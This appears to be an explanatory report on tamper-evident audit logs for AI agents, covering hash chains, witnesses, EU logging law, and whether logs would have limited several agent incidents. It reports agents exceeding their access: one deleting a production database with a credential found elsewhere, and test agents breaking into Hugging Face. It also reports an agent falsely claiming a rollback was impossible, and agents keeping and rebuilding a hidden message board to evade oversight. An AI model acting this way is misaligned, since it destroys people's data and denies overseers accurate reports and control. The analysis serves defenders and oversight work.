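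A gateway on a separate machine is harder for an agent to interfere with. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a gateway, which logs every decision to allow or refuse a tool call. The agent's machine holds no keys, so the agent can't easily bypass the gateway unless it finds a token elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did.

People also use gateways between the agent and the model. In *Show HN*, a Hacker News user asked why halo-record doesn't work that way. Its developer, posting as brian_kuan, replied that such a gateway is "blind" to an agent reading a database or sending an email, because those things happen in the agent's own code. This is only partly right, because the gateway can usually record the model's request for a tool and the result the program sends back. But it can't record actions that the program doesn't report to the model, and it can't independently verify the results that are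 reported.

The target system's log is the best evidence of what happened to the data, because the database must receive a command to carry it out. The log's main weakness is that it may not show which agent or person sent the command if they share a token. A company also needs the logs of every system its agents can reach, and an outside provider may not share them.

It is therefore best to keep a log in the agent's program or at a gateway and compare it with the target's log. The comparison is much easier if each request has an ID that appears in both logs. Halo-record can import gateway logs and other existing records. It labels every entry with its origin, so a reader can tell whether halo-record captured an action directly or copied it from another log.

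### The hash chain

The operator needs to know if someone changes the entries. The usual method is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Halo-record uses a standard one, SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 64 characters long. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

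A separate fingerprint for each record wouldn't reveal that a record was missing, so the recorder links them in a hash chain:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)`

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and h_i is the record's fingerprint. The calculation includes the previous record's fingerprint, h_(i-1), so each fingerprint depends on the entire log up to that point. The first record has no predecessor, so halo-record uses 64 zeros as the previous fingerprint.

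An example log has three records. In the first, the agent reads the bookings table. In the second, it deletes the table, and in the third, it reports that the page is fixed. The table below uses invented three-character fingerprints for brevity.

| | Original log | Deletion removed | Deletion removed and chain recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent reads the table** | 7c1 | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| **Agent deletes the table** | e40 | – | – |
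| **Agent reports success** | 2b9 | 2b9 | d58 |
| **Result of the check** | Passes | Fails | Passes |

To check a log, software recalculates every fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. In the middle column, someone has removed the deletion and changed nothing else. The report of success now comes right after the first record, so the software combines the report with 7c1 and gets d58. The check fails because the stored fingerprint is 2b9. Rewording the second record to say that the agent only read the table would also make the check fail.

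The recorder has to write every record in exactly the same form, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the fingerprint and set off a false alarm. Halo-record follows a published standard for arranging JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format instead, because programs can write the same number or accented letter in JSON in more than one way.

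### Why an operator can rewrite the chain

The last column of the table shows the weakness of a hash chain. Whoever removes the record of the deletion can also replace 2b9 with d58, and the log then passes the check. Calculating the new hashes requires no password or key, and an ordinary laptop could do it for thousands of records in well under a second.

A chain that only the operator holds can't prove that the records are unedited if the operator is the person you distrust, because an operator who can delete a bad day's records and recalculate the chain can just as easily reword them. This contradicts the documentation for *halo-record*, in which Kuan writes that such a chain proves that "nothing was edited or reordered after the fact", although it can't prove that nothing is missing. Zorz repeats Kuan's distinction. A Hacker News user called derdi objected to the claim about editing in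 July, and Kuan replied that the protection comes from publishing fingerprints at regular intervals.

The package's demonstration can give the same false impression. Users delete a line from a log and the report detects the change, but only because they haven't recalculated the chain afterwards.

Digital signatures solve part of the problem. The recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key therefore can't rewrite it undetected. An operator who has the key still can, by signing the altered records. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format.

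To guard against the operator, an outsider, which Halo-record calls a witness, has to hold a fingerprint. The operator periodically sends the witness the number of records and the latest fingerprint (3 and 2b9 in the example). If the operator later presents a log with two records ending in d58, the witness's copy reveals the change. The operator can still add records, because anyone can recalculate the chain up to the third record and check that it gives 2b9.

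Another Hacker News user asked what the chain was good for, since a customer who already had a copy of the log could detect changes without it. With the chain, a single fingerprint represents the whole log, so the witness needs to store only a few dozen characters and never has to read the customer's data.

The witness protects only the records that existed when it last received a fingerprint. If the operator sends one every midnight and an agent deletes a database at 4 p.m., the operator has eight hours to alter the records of the deletion before the next fingerprint is due. Sending fingerprints every few minutes would leave much less time. The witness should also check that each expected fingerprint arrives, because an operator who wants to hide an incident could stop sending them.

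The witness must also be someone the reader of the log trusts. A witness run by the seller is no use to a suspicious customer. Kuan hopes to pay for the project by running a witness service, so he has an interest in making one seem necessary. Derdi argued that a seller could send the records straight to the customer instead of paying a third party. That would work well for a customer who is willing to store them. An outside witness is more useful when insurers, auditors or several customers may need to check the same log years later. Another user pointed out that no well-known organization has offered to act as a witness.

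Operators can also put a fingerprint where they can't alter it, such as in storage that blocks changes and deletions for a set period, with a timestamping service, or in a public log that anyone can inspect. Some researchers prefer a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes one and notes that a log kept in the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

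Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their system around a blockchain, but they consider a hash chain and unchangeable storage sufficient for a company checking its own agents. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may find a timestamping service or public log simpler and cheaper. A blockchain is worth the extra effort mainly when companies get into a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

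### Merkle trees

A plain hash chain is awkward for checking a single record. Suppose a log has 17,000 records, roughly the number of actions in the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor wants to check record 9,000 against the final fingerprint. The auditor needs that record, the fingerprint before it and all 8,000 records that follow, some of which may contain another customer's data.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the recorder hashes the fingerprints of records 1 and 2 together, then those of records 3 and 4. It hashes the two results together to get a single fingerprint for all four records, called the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the record, the fingerprint of record 4 and the combined fingerprint of records 1 and 2. The auditor calculates the root from these and checks that it matches the original,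 without needing to read the other three records.

Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Fourteen levels are enough for 16,384 records and fifteen for 32,768, so a proof for any of the 17,000 records needs at most 15 hashes. At 32 bytes each, 15 hashes take up 480 bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine trees and chains. They group records into batches, build a tree for each batch, and link the roots in a chain, so a missing batch leaves a break in the chain. With 100 records in a batch, proving that a record belongs to its batch takes at most seven hashes. They put only the linked roots on the blockchain, which cost $2.30 per 100,000 records in their test. At that rate, 17,000 records would cost about 39 cents.

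The recorder also adds little overhead, with a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. At that rate, 17,000 records would take less than a second in total and fill about 9 megabytes. Overhead is therefore a poor reason not to protect a log this way, although storing the full contents of every action would take more space.

In their tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different versions of the log, with no false alarms. This mostly shows that they built it correctly, since the mathematics should reveal any such change to records whose fingerprints the operator can no longer tamper with.

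### What the mathematics can't fix

Hashes can't reveal that an entry is missing if the recorder never wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. A witness can show that an operator removed a record after sending its fingerprint, but not that an agent did something the recorder never captured, so Kuan goes too far in presenting a witness as the way to prove completeness. Comparing the audit trail with the target system's own log is more helpful, because a deletion that appears only in the database's log shows that the recorder missed it.

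A witness also can't reveal what a seller does outside the agent. As derdi pointed out, a company could give its customer a perfect log of the agent's work and separately copy the customer's data for its own purposes.

An entry can be false when it is written. If an agent reports that it tested a backup when it hadn't, a log that relies on the report will preserve the mistake. In the documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, a small open-source logging tool, the developer warns that a "tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still a hallucination with a checksum". A log should therefore record the responses from the tools an agent uses, not the agent's description of them. An intruder who controls the machine can still invent new entries, but older entries remain trustworthy if an outsider already holds a fingerprint that covers them.

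Someone can also cut off the end of a log. In the three-record example, removing the last two entries leaves a single record that passes every check. This is a serious weakness because the last entries often describe the accident. If the operator had already sent the witness a count, that count would reveal the cut. In Sharif's format, each session ends with a closing record, so a log without one should make a reader suspicious. However, an operator who controls the recorder could write a new ending.

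Signatures are reliable only while the private key stays secret. Anyone who steals the key can sign false records that look genuine, and replacing the key doesn't show which recent records are false. Fingerprints that a witness received before the theft still protect the earlier records. Keeping the key on a separate machine makes theft harder, especially if neither the agent nor the people who manage it can log in there.

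Detailed logs can also become a privacy problem. An agent that handles bookings may process names, phone numbers and passwords, and a complete log of its inputs would contain all of them. Halo-record stores a fingerprint of each input and a short summary, after removing anything that looks like a secret or personal data. Zorz reports that the filter searches for common patterns, so it could miss a password in an unusual format or a sensitive remark in plain English. Kuan's claim that such data stays out of the records "by construction" is therefore too confident.

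Fingerprints don't guarantee privacy. There are few enough possible phone numbers that someone could hash them all and look for a match. And if the log contains only a fingerprint of a long command, an investigator can't read the command unless someone kept a copy elsewhere.

Encryption is a better compromise for companies that may need the details. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record's contents with its own key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three records and keep thousands of others private. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, everything in that batch becomes readable.

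*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete old data without breaking the chain. The chain covers a fingerprint of each record's private contents rather than the encrypted contents themselves, so the operator can erase the contents after a set time and the chain still passes its check. The log continues to show that a decision took place and what the outcome was.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems, but the rules don't apply yet and probably wouldn't cover most of the agents involved in the deletions and break-ins described so far.

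The main rule, the European Commission's *Article 12* on record-keeping, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to a system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee its use.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The Act's Annex III covers sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, generally where a fault could endanger someone. An agent that fixes code for a car rental business would not normally fall under either annex, but the same agent could become subject to the rules if a company sold it for choosing whom to hire.

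Both providers and deployers must keep the logs. Providers are companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell or release it under their own name. Deployers are companies that use it in their work. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same minimum. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The appropriate period may be longer depending on the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can also change it.

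The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Nine days before that date, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers often replace the model underlying an agent, so agents could lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

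Buyers should be careful with products that promise compliance, because some published information is wrong. Sharif's draft is dated 19 August 2026, almost four weeks after the EU published the postponement, but still gives August 2026 as the start date. It also claims that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognized standards or common specifications, but the official text contains no such requirement.

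Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses either. It specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could probably comply with an ordinary log that its own staff can edit. This is a weakness in the law, because six months of records are of limited use to an investigator who can't tell whether the company changed them.

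Private rules may fill the gap sooner. Kuan told Zorz that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logs and that insurers have begun to ask about them. He has an obvious interest in this being true. He also said that most of halo-record's users so far are engineers and researchers trying it out.

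## Would an audit trail have prevented or limited these incidents?

An audit trail would not have prevented the deletions at PocketOS or Replit, because recording an action doesn't stop it. It could have limited the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted for days. But OpenAI already had detailed records of what its agents were doing, and nobody read them in time.

Wizard Watcher cited incidents like these in its launch release, implying that an audit trail would have helped. It is unclear whether its product can also block actions, so it is fairest to assess only what a record could have done, along with an alarm if someone had set one up.

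| Would a record have... | PocketOS | Replit | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped the action?** | No | No | No |
| **Raised an alarm in time?** | No, the deletion took nine seconds | Probably not | Yes, if someone at OpenAI had been reading it |
| **Helped recovery?** | Slightly | Slightly, by showing whether the agent had tested a rollback | A lot, by showing which credentials to replace |
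| **Settled who was responsible?** | It would show what the agent did, but not who was to blame | Same as PocketOS | Yes, but only once two companies compared records |

### PocketOS

A recorder would have logged the agent's request, but the request would still have gone to Railway. To prevent the deletion, someone would have had to receive an alarm, understand it and revoke the token within nine seconds. OpenAI's new target for notifying staff of a problem is 30 minutes, 200 times as long. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a running list of agent failures kept by the software company Oso, describes deletions and other harmful changes as "often executed in seconds".

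The best time for an alarm was earlier, when the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. It is unclear how long the agent took to use the token. Coding agents also read many files, some of which contain credentials, so such an alarm would often be false.

An audit trail would have done little to help recover the data. The missing bookings came from the rental firms' customers, so the agent's audit trail would never have contained them. Crane also knew within ten minutes that the database was gone. To restore it he needed a copy, which Railway had.

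Nobody disputes that the agent sent the request. Crane, Railway and their critics disagree about whether the token should have been so powerful, whether Railway's warnings were clear enough and whether PocketOS should have kept its own backups, and a log of the agent's actions can't settle those questions. A log could show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before the deletion, which would be better evidence than the agent's "confession". It can also help correct secondhand accounts. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* reports that the agent destroyed PocketOS's entire codebase, but the request that Railway published deletes a volume, and Crane described losing a database.

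Railway's 48-hour delay makes an audit trail much more valuable, because an alert about an unnoticed deletion would reach the owner in time to undo it.

### Replit

Lemkin's code freeze was better suited to an alarm, since any change to the database during the freeze was forbidden. But software that can recognize a forbidden change before it runs could block it instead of just sending an alert. An alert sent afterwards would have reached Lemkin too late to prevent the deletion of his data.

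A record would have helped Lemkin judge the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible. If the log showed no rollback attempt, he would have known the agent was guessing. A dated transcript could also settle which problem his eleven warnings were about, but settling that wouldn't change much, because Masad had already accepted that Replit should have made the deletion impossible.

### Hugging Face

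OpenAI's transcripts contained its agents' reasoning and tool calls, so they were effectively an audit trail. That makes the attack a good test of whether an unread audit trail can limit an incident, and this one did not slow the agents down.

The attack was slow enough to leave time to act. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET writes that a talk by OpenAI staff dispelled the idea that it happened at lightning speed. Hugging Face's figures support him. The 17,613 actions it recovered took place over about 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute, rising to about five on Saturday, the busiest day. The true numbers are probably higher, but an alert within half an hour of the first command on a Hugging Face server would still have left most of the roughly 13 hours that the agents needed to get high-level access in several clusters.

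OpenAI could have known even sooner. An agent asked on the message board for Hugging Face credentials before the break-in, and another found some on 10 July. Anyone who read those messages that day could have stopped the test before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

But the board held far too much for anyone to read. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). US agencies have warned companies against relying on AI alone. METR's experience supports the warning, since the model its investigators used to search the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

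An alarm also achieves little if the response doesn't last. According to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026), OpenAI found the message board in early July and shut it down, but the agents rebuilt it four days later. OpenAI's later report suggests that staff erased the board only by accident, but either way the agents were soon using it again.

Hugging Face's alarm seems to have had a similar problem. VectorCertain, which sells software for checking agents' actions, quotes Kyle Ryan of Pensar, who reviewed the attack. He concluded that Hugging Face's tools had connected the suspicious signals but never raised their priority or paged the on-call team. He called it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". If he is right, Hugging Face had the information it needed and could have acted sooner with better paging rules. Hugging Face has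 since changed those rules.

### What the victim could see

Hugging Face couldn't read OpenAI's transcripts during the attack, and it didn't learn whose agents were responsible until 20 July. A victim normally needs the operator's cooperation or a court order to see the operator's audit trail, so Hugging Face was fortunate that OpenAI came forward. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If the researchers are right, most of the victims have only their own logs and may not have noticed anything.

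Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own logs, but it also needed the agents' logs to reconstruct what they had done. A more careful attacker wouldn't have left those logs behind. Tamper-evident records wouldn't have solved this problem, because a hash chain is useful only to someone who has the log.

Potential victims would do better to make their own logs usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack hits. Hugging Face had trouble using its logs because commercial models refused much of the analysis. It turned to GLM 5.2, but SANS, an organization that trains security staff, points out that Hugging Face hadn't evaluated that model for hidden behaviour. A company that plans to use a model in an emergency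 should evaluate it beforehand, because if the model misreads the logs, the company could fail to revoke a stolen credential.

Attacking agents leave evidence that victims can find. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which agents left "distinct operational traces" while using standard tools. Both work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that look for such traces. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zorz (2026) also writes that attackers who use agents give up stealth for speed.

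An inexpensive way to exploit this is a canary token, a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. When someone tries it, the owner gets an alert that is almost certainly genuine. SANS argues that an agent issuing thousands of commands could set one off within the first hour, while a careful human might avoid it. Hugging Face's team said it should have had such decoys. They could have alerted staff on Saturday that someone was collecting credentials, though they wouldn't have blocked the agents.

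### What would have worked better?

Five other measures would have protected data from deletion better than an audit trail. Each has drawbacks, and most would have made little difference at Hugging Face, where the agents copied data but destroyed very little.

| | Against the deletions | Against the Hugging Face attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow credential scope** | Prevents them if the credential can't delete data | Limits how far intruders can go | Work to set up; tasks that fail for lack of permission |
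| **Pre-execution check** | Prevents those it recognizes | Helps if OpenAI uses it | Upkeep; harmless actions blocked by mistake |
| **Human approval for deletion** | Prevents them if the person understands the request | Very little | Delays; people approving without reading |
| **Delayed deletion** | Makes them reversible for a time | Very little | Extra storage; private data kept for longer |
| **Backups the agent can't reach** | Restores most of the data | Very little | Storage, testing and a second system to secure |

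Narrow scope is the only one of the five that both a victim and an operator can use effectively. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, writes that the more permissions a user grants an agent, the more damage its failure can do. At PocketOS, a token that could only change web addresses would have made the deletion impossible. At Hugging Face, each server held credentials for other systems, and narrower credentials would have made it harder for the agents to move between systems.

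Restricting an agent's access mostly takes staff time. Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to prepare before anything goes wrong by listing every key, account and token an AI system uses and working out what they can isolate "without breaking production". That is a lot of work for a small firm, and the list goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool. An agent with narrow permissions will also sometimes get stuck, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to give it a broader token. In PocketOS's case, Railway also didn't offer the token the company needed.

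Pre-execution checks are more flexible, since they can let an agent delete a temporary file but not a customer database. But they need constant adjustment, and people will get annoyed and switch off a check that blocks too much. The checks also have to cover every route to the database, including the one the PocketOS agent took with the token it found.

Human approval works best when requests are rare. Crane would almost certainly have rejected a request to delete a volume during a routine staging task, and Lemkin would have rejected any deletion during his freeze. But a business whose agents clean up hundreds of test databases a day would need someone to answer requests at all hours, or its agents would sit idle overnight. The person answering may also stop reading the requests after approving fifty harmless ones.

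A delay avoids both problems because agents can keep working and nobody has to approve anything. The provider must store deleted data for two more days, which usually costs little. Privacy is a more serious concern, since a firm that has promised to erase a customer's records will still hold them during the delay. Delaying the deletion of volumes also doesn't stop an agent from overwriting records inside one, and at Replit the agent ran destructive commands on the database itself.

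Separate backups protect against the widest range of accidents, including human error and the failure of a provider. A firm that restores from one still loses whatever changed since the last copy. It also has to test the copies regularly and protect a second full set of customer data from thieves. For a business the size of PocketOS, backups still seem the best first purchase, ahead of any product that records or checks what agents do.

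### Is detection always too late?

VectorCertain argues that security tools failed at Hugging Face because detecting attacks after they start is inherently unsuited to agents. It says stolen credentials look legitimate when used, harmful traffic can go to addresses a company already allows, agents can disguise their actions so that logs are hard to read, and they act too fast for people to respond. Its product, SecureAgent, therefore allows or blocks each action before it runs.

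This argument is right about PocketOS, where any warning would have come too late, but it is much weaker for the Hugging Face attack, which VectorCertain wrote about. The company's founder, Joseph Conroy, describes an adversary "operating at 10-millisecond intervals", which is about two thousand times faster than the average rate in Hugging Face's records. VectorCertain also says the roughly 17,000 actions took place in a single weekend, but they were spread over five days. Disguising the actions didn't work especially well, since Hugging Face's AI agents decoded most of the hidden ones within hours.

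The release also undermines its own claim that detection was blind. Conroy says Hugging Face's tools "largely saw" the attack and that the failure was in escalating it. That is a reason to fix how alerts are escalated, but it doesn't show that no alarm could have worked.

VectorCertain's main evidence comes from MITRE, a US nonprofit that tests security products. VectorCertain says all nine products in one round of tests scored 0 percent for protection against attacks that use valid cloud accounts. That would be a poor result, but a protection score measures whether a product blocked an attack, so the products may still have detected the attacks.

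VectorCertain says SecureAgent scores 100 percent on the same type of attack, makes each decision in under 10 milliseconds and wrongly blocks one in 160,000 harmless actions. These figures come from the company's internal tests, and it says they are separate from any score MITRE has published. The error rate is particularly doubtful. The release describes 7,000 test scenarios, 5,857 of them attacks, and another 14,208 trials. Even if all of those trials had been harmless, they would be far too few to measure an error that happens once in 160,000 actions.

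A check before an action can fail for the same reasons as detection after it. If a stolen credential looks legitimate to a monitoring tool, it will also look legitimate to a check that has no information about the agent's assigned task. Some harmful actions don't look dangerous. Oso describes an agent at Meta that posted an answer on an internal forum without explicit approval. An employee followed its advice, which led to a data breach. A check for destructive commands would probably have allowed the post.

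Persistence makes this worse. Suppose a check catches 99 percent of harmful actions and an agent tries 100 different ones. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is

`1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63`

or 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns from each refusal might do better than this. Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, but the agents kept trying until enough of them worked.

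A company can use records to find out what its checks missed. In *AI Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that after approving an agent, a company still needs to understand how it behaves in use. Cunningham works for Darktrace, which sells monitoring, but OpenAI's experience supports the argument, since OpenAI improved its monitors by studying the records of this attack. VectorCertain seems to partly agree, since its product SecureAgent includes an audit layer. The company says it makes no claim about whether SecureAgent would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face.

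Hugging Face couldn't have installed such a check on OpenAI's agents in any case. It could only control what its own servers accepted.

### What NIST recommends, and for whom

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go beyond their instructions. NIST develops technical standards, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects government networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI, so the document also covers what most people would call AI agents.

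The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Those policies can be implicit, so the PocketOS incident would probably count even though the company had no rule that plainly covered deleting a volume. The Replit incident probably would too. The deletion at DataTalks.Club probably wouldn't, because Grigorev let the command run.

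The ten practices put prevention before record-keeping. The first covers technical controls, including the minimum necessary access, a short list of permitted network addresses, automatic enforcement of rules and a fast way to shut agents down. Clear instructions are also listed, but only as one control among ten. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", which fairly describes what happened with PocketOS's token. Monitoring is the third practice, and collecting and keeping evidence is the fifth. An audit trail would help with both, but a company that bought one and did nothing else would still lack the technical controls in the first practice.

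According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to be told the risks and then be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This would have been useful in early July, when OpenAI restarted its tests and the leaders who had dealt with the crash didn't know about the message board.

Parnes (2026), in the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". This criticism has some support in the guidance, whose main audience is organizations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The guidance also distinguishes a control incident, where an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its data is the target. In July, OpenAI had a control incident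 and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. The ten practices are mainly about managing control incidents.

The guidance does cover victims, however. The agencies recommend that operators set up a channel for reports from affected third parties, and their eighth practice is to coordinate with them. The NSA (2026) calls the guidance "particularly crucial" for network defenders, among others. But a reporting channel is useful only to a victim that knows whose agents attacked it. Hugging Face went a week without knowing, so it would have had nobody to contact. Parnes's criticism therefore seems fair, at least for the first days of an attack, when a victim most needs help.

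More guidance may follow. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Hugging Face did not develop, deploy or use the agents that attacked it, so NIST would do well to add outside victims to these groups.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, with other agencies, has already published guidance for organizations that build or use agents, which suits a business like PocketOS better than rules for testing the most advanced models. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had issued defensive measures for government agencies and critical infrastructure. Faster containment is the right priority for victims, because OpenAI's agents needed only one night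 to get from a single Hugging Face server into several clusters.
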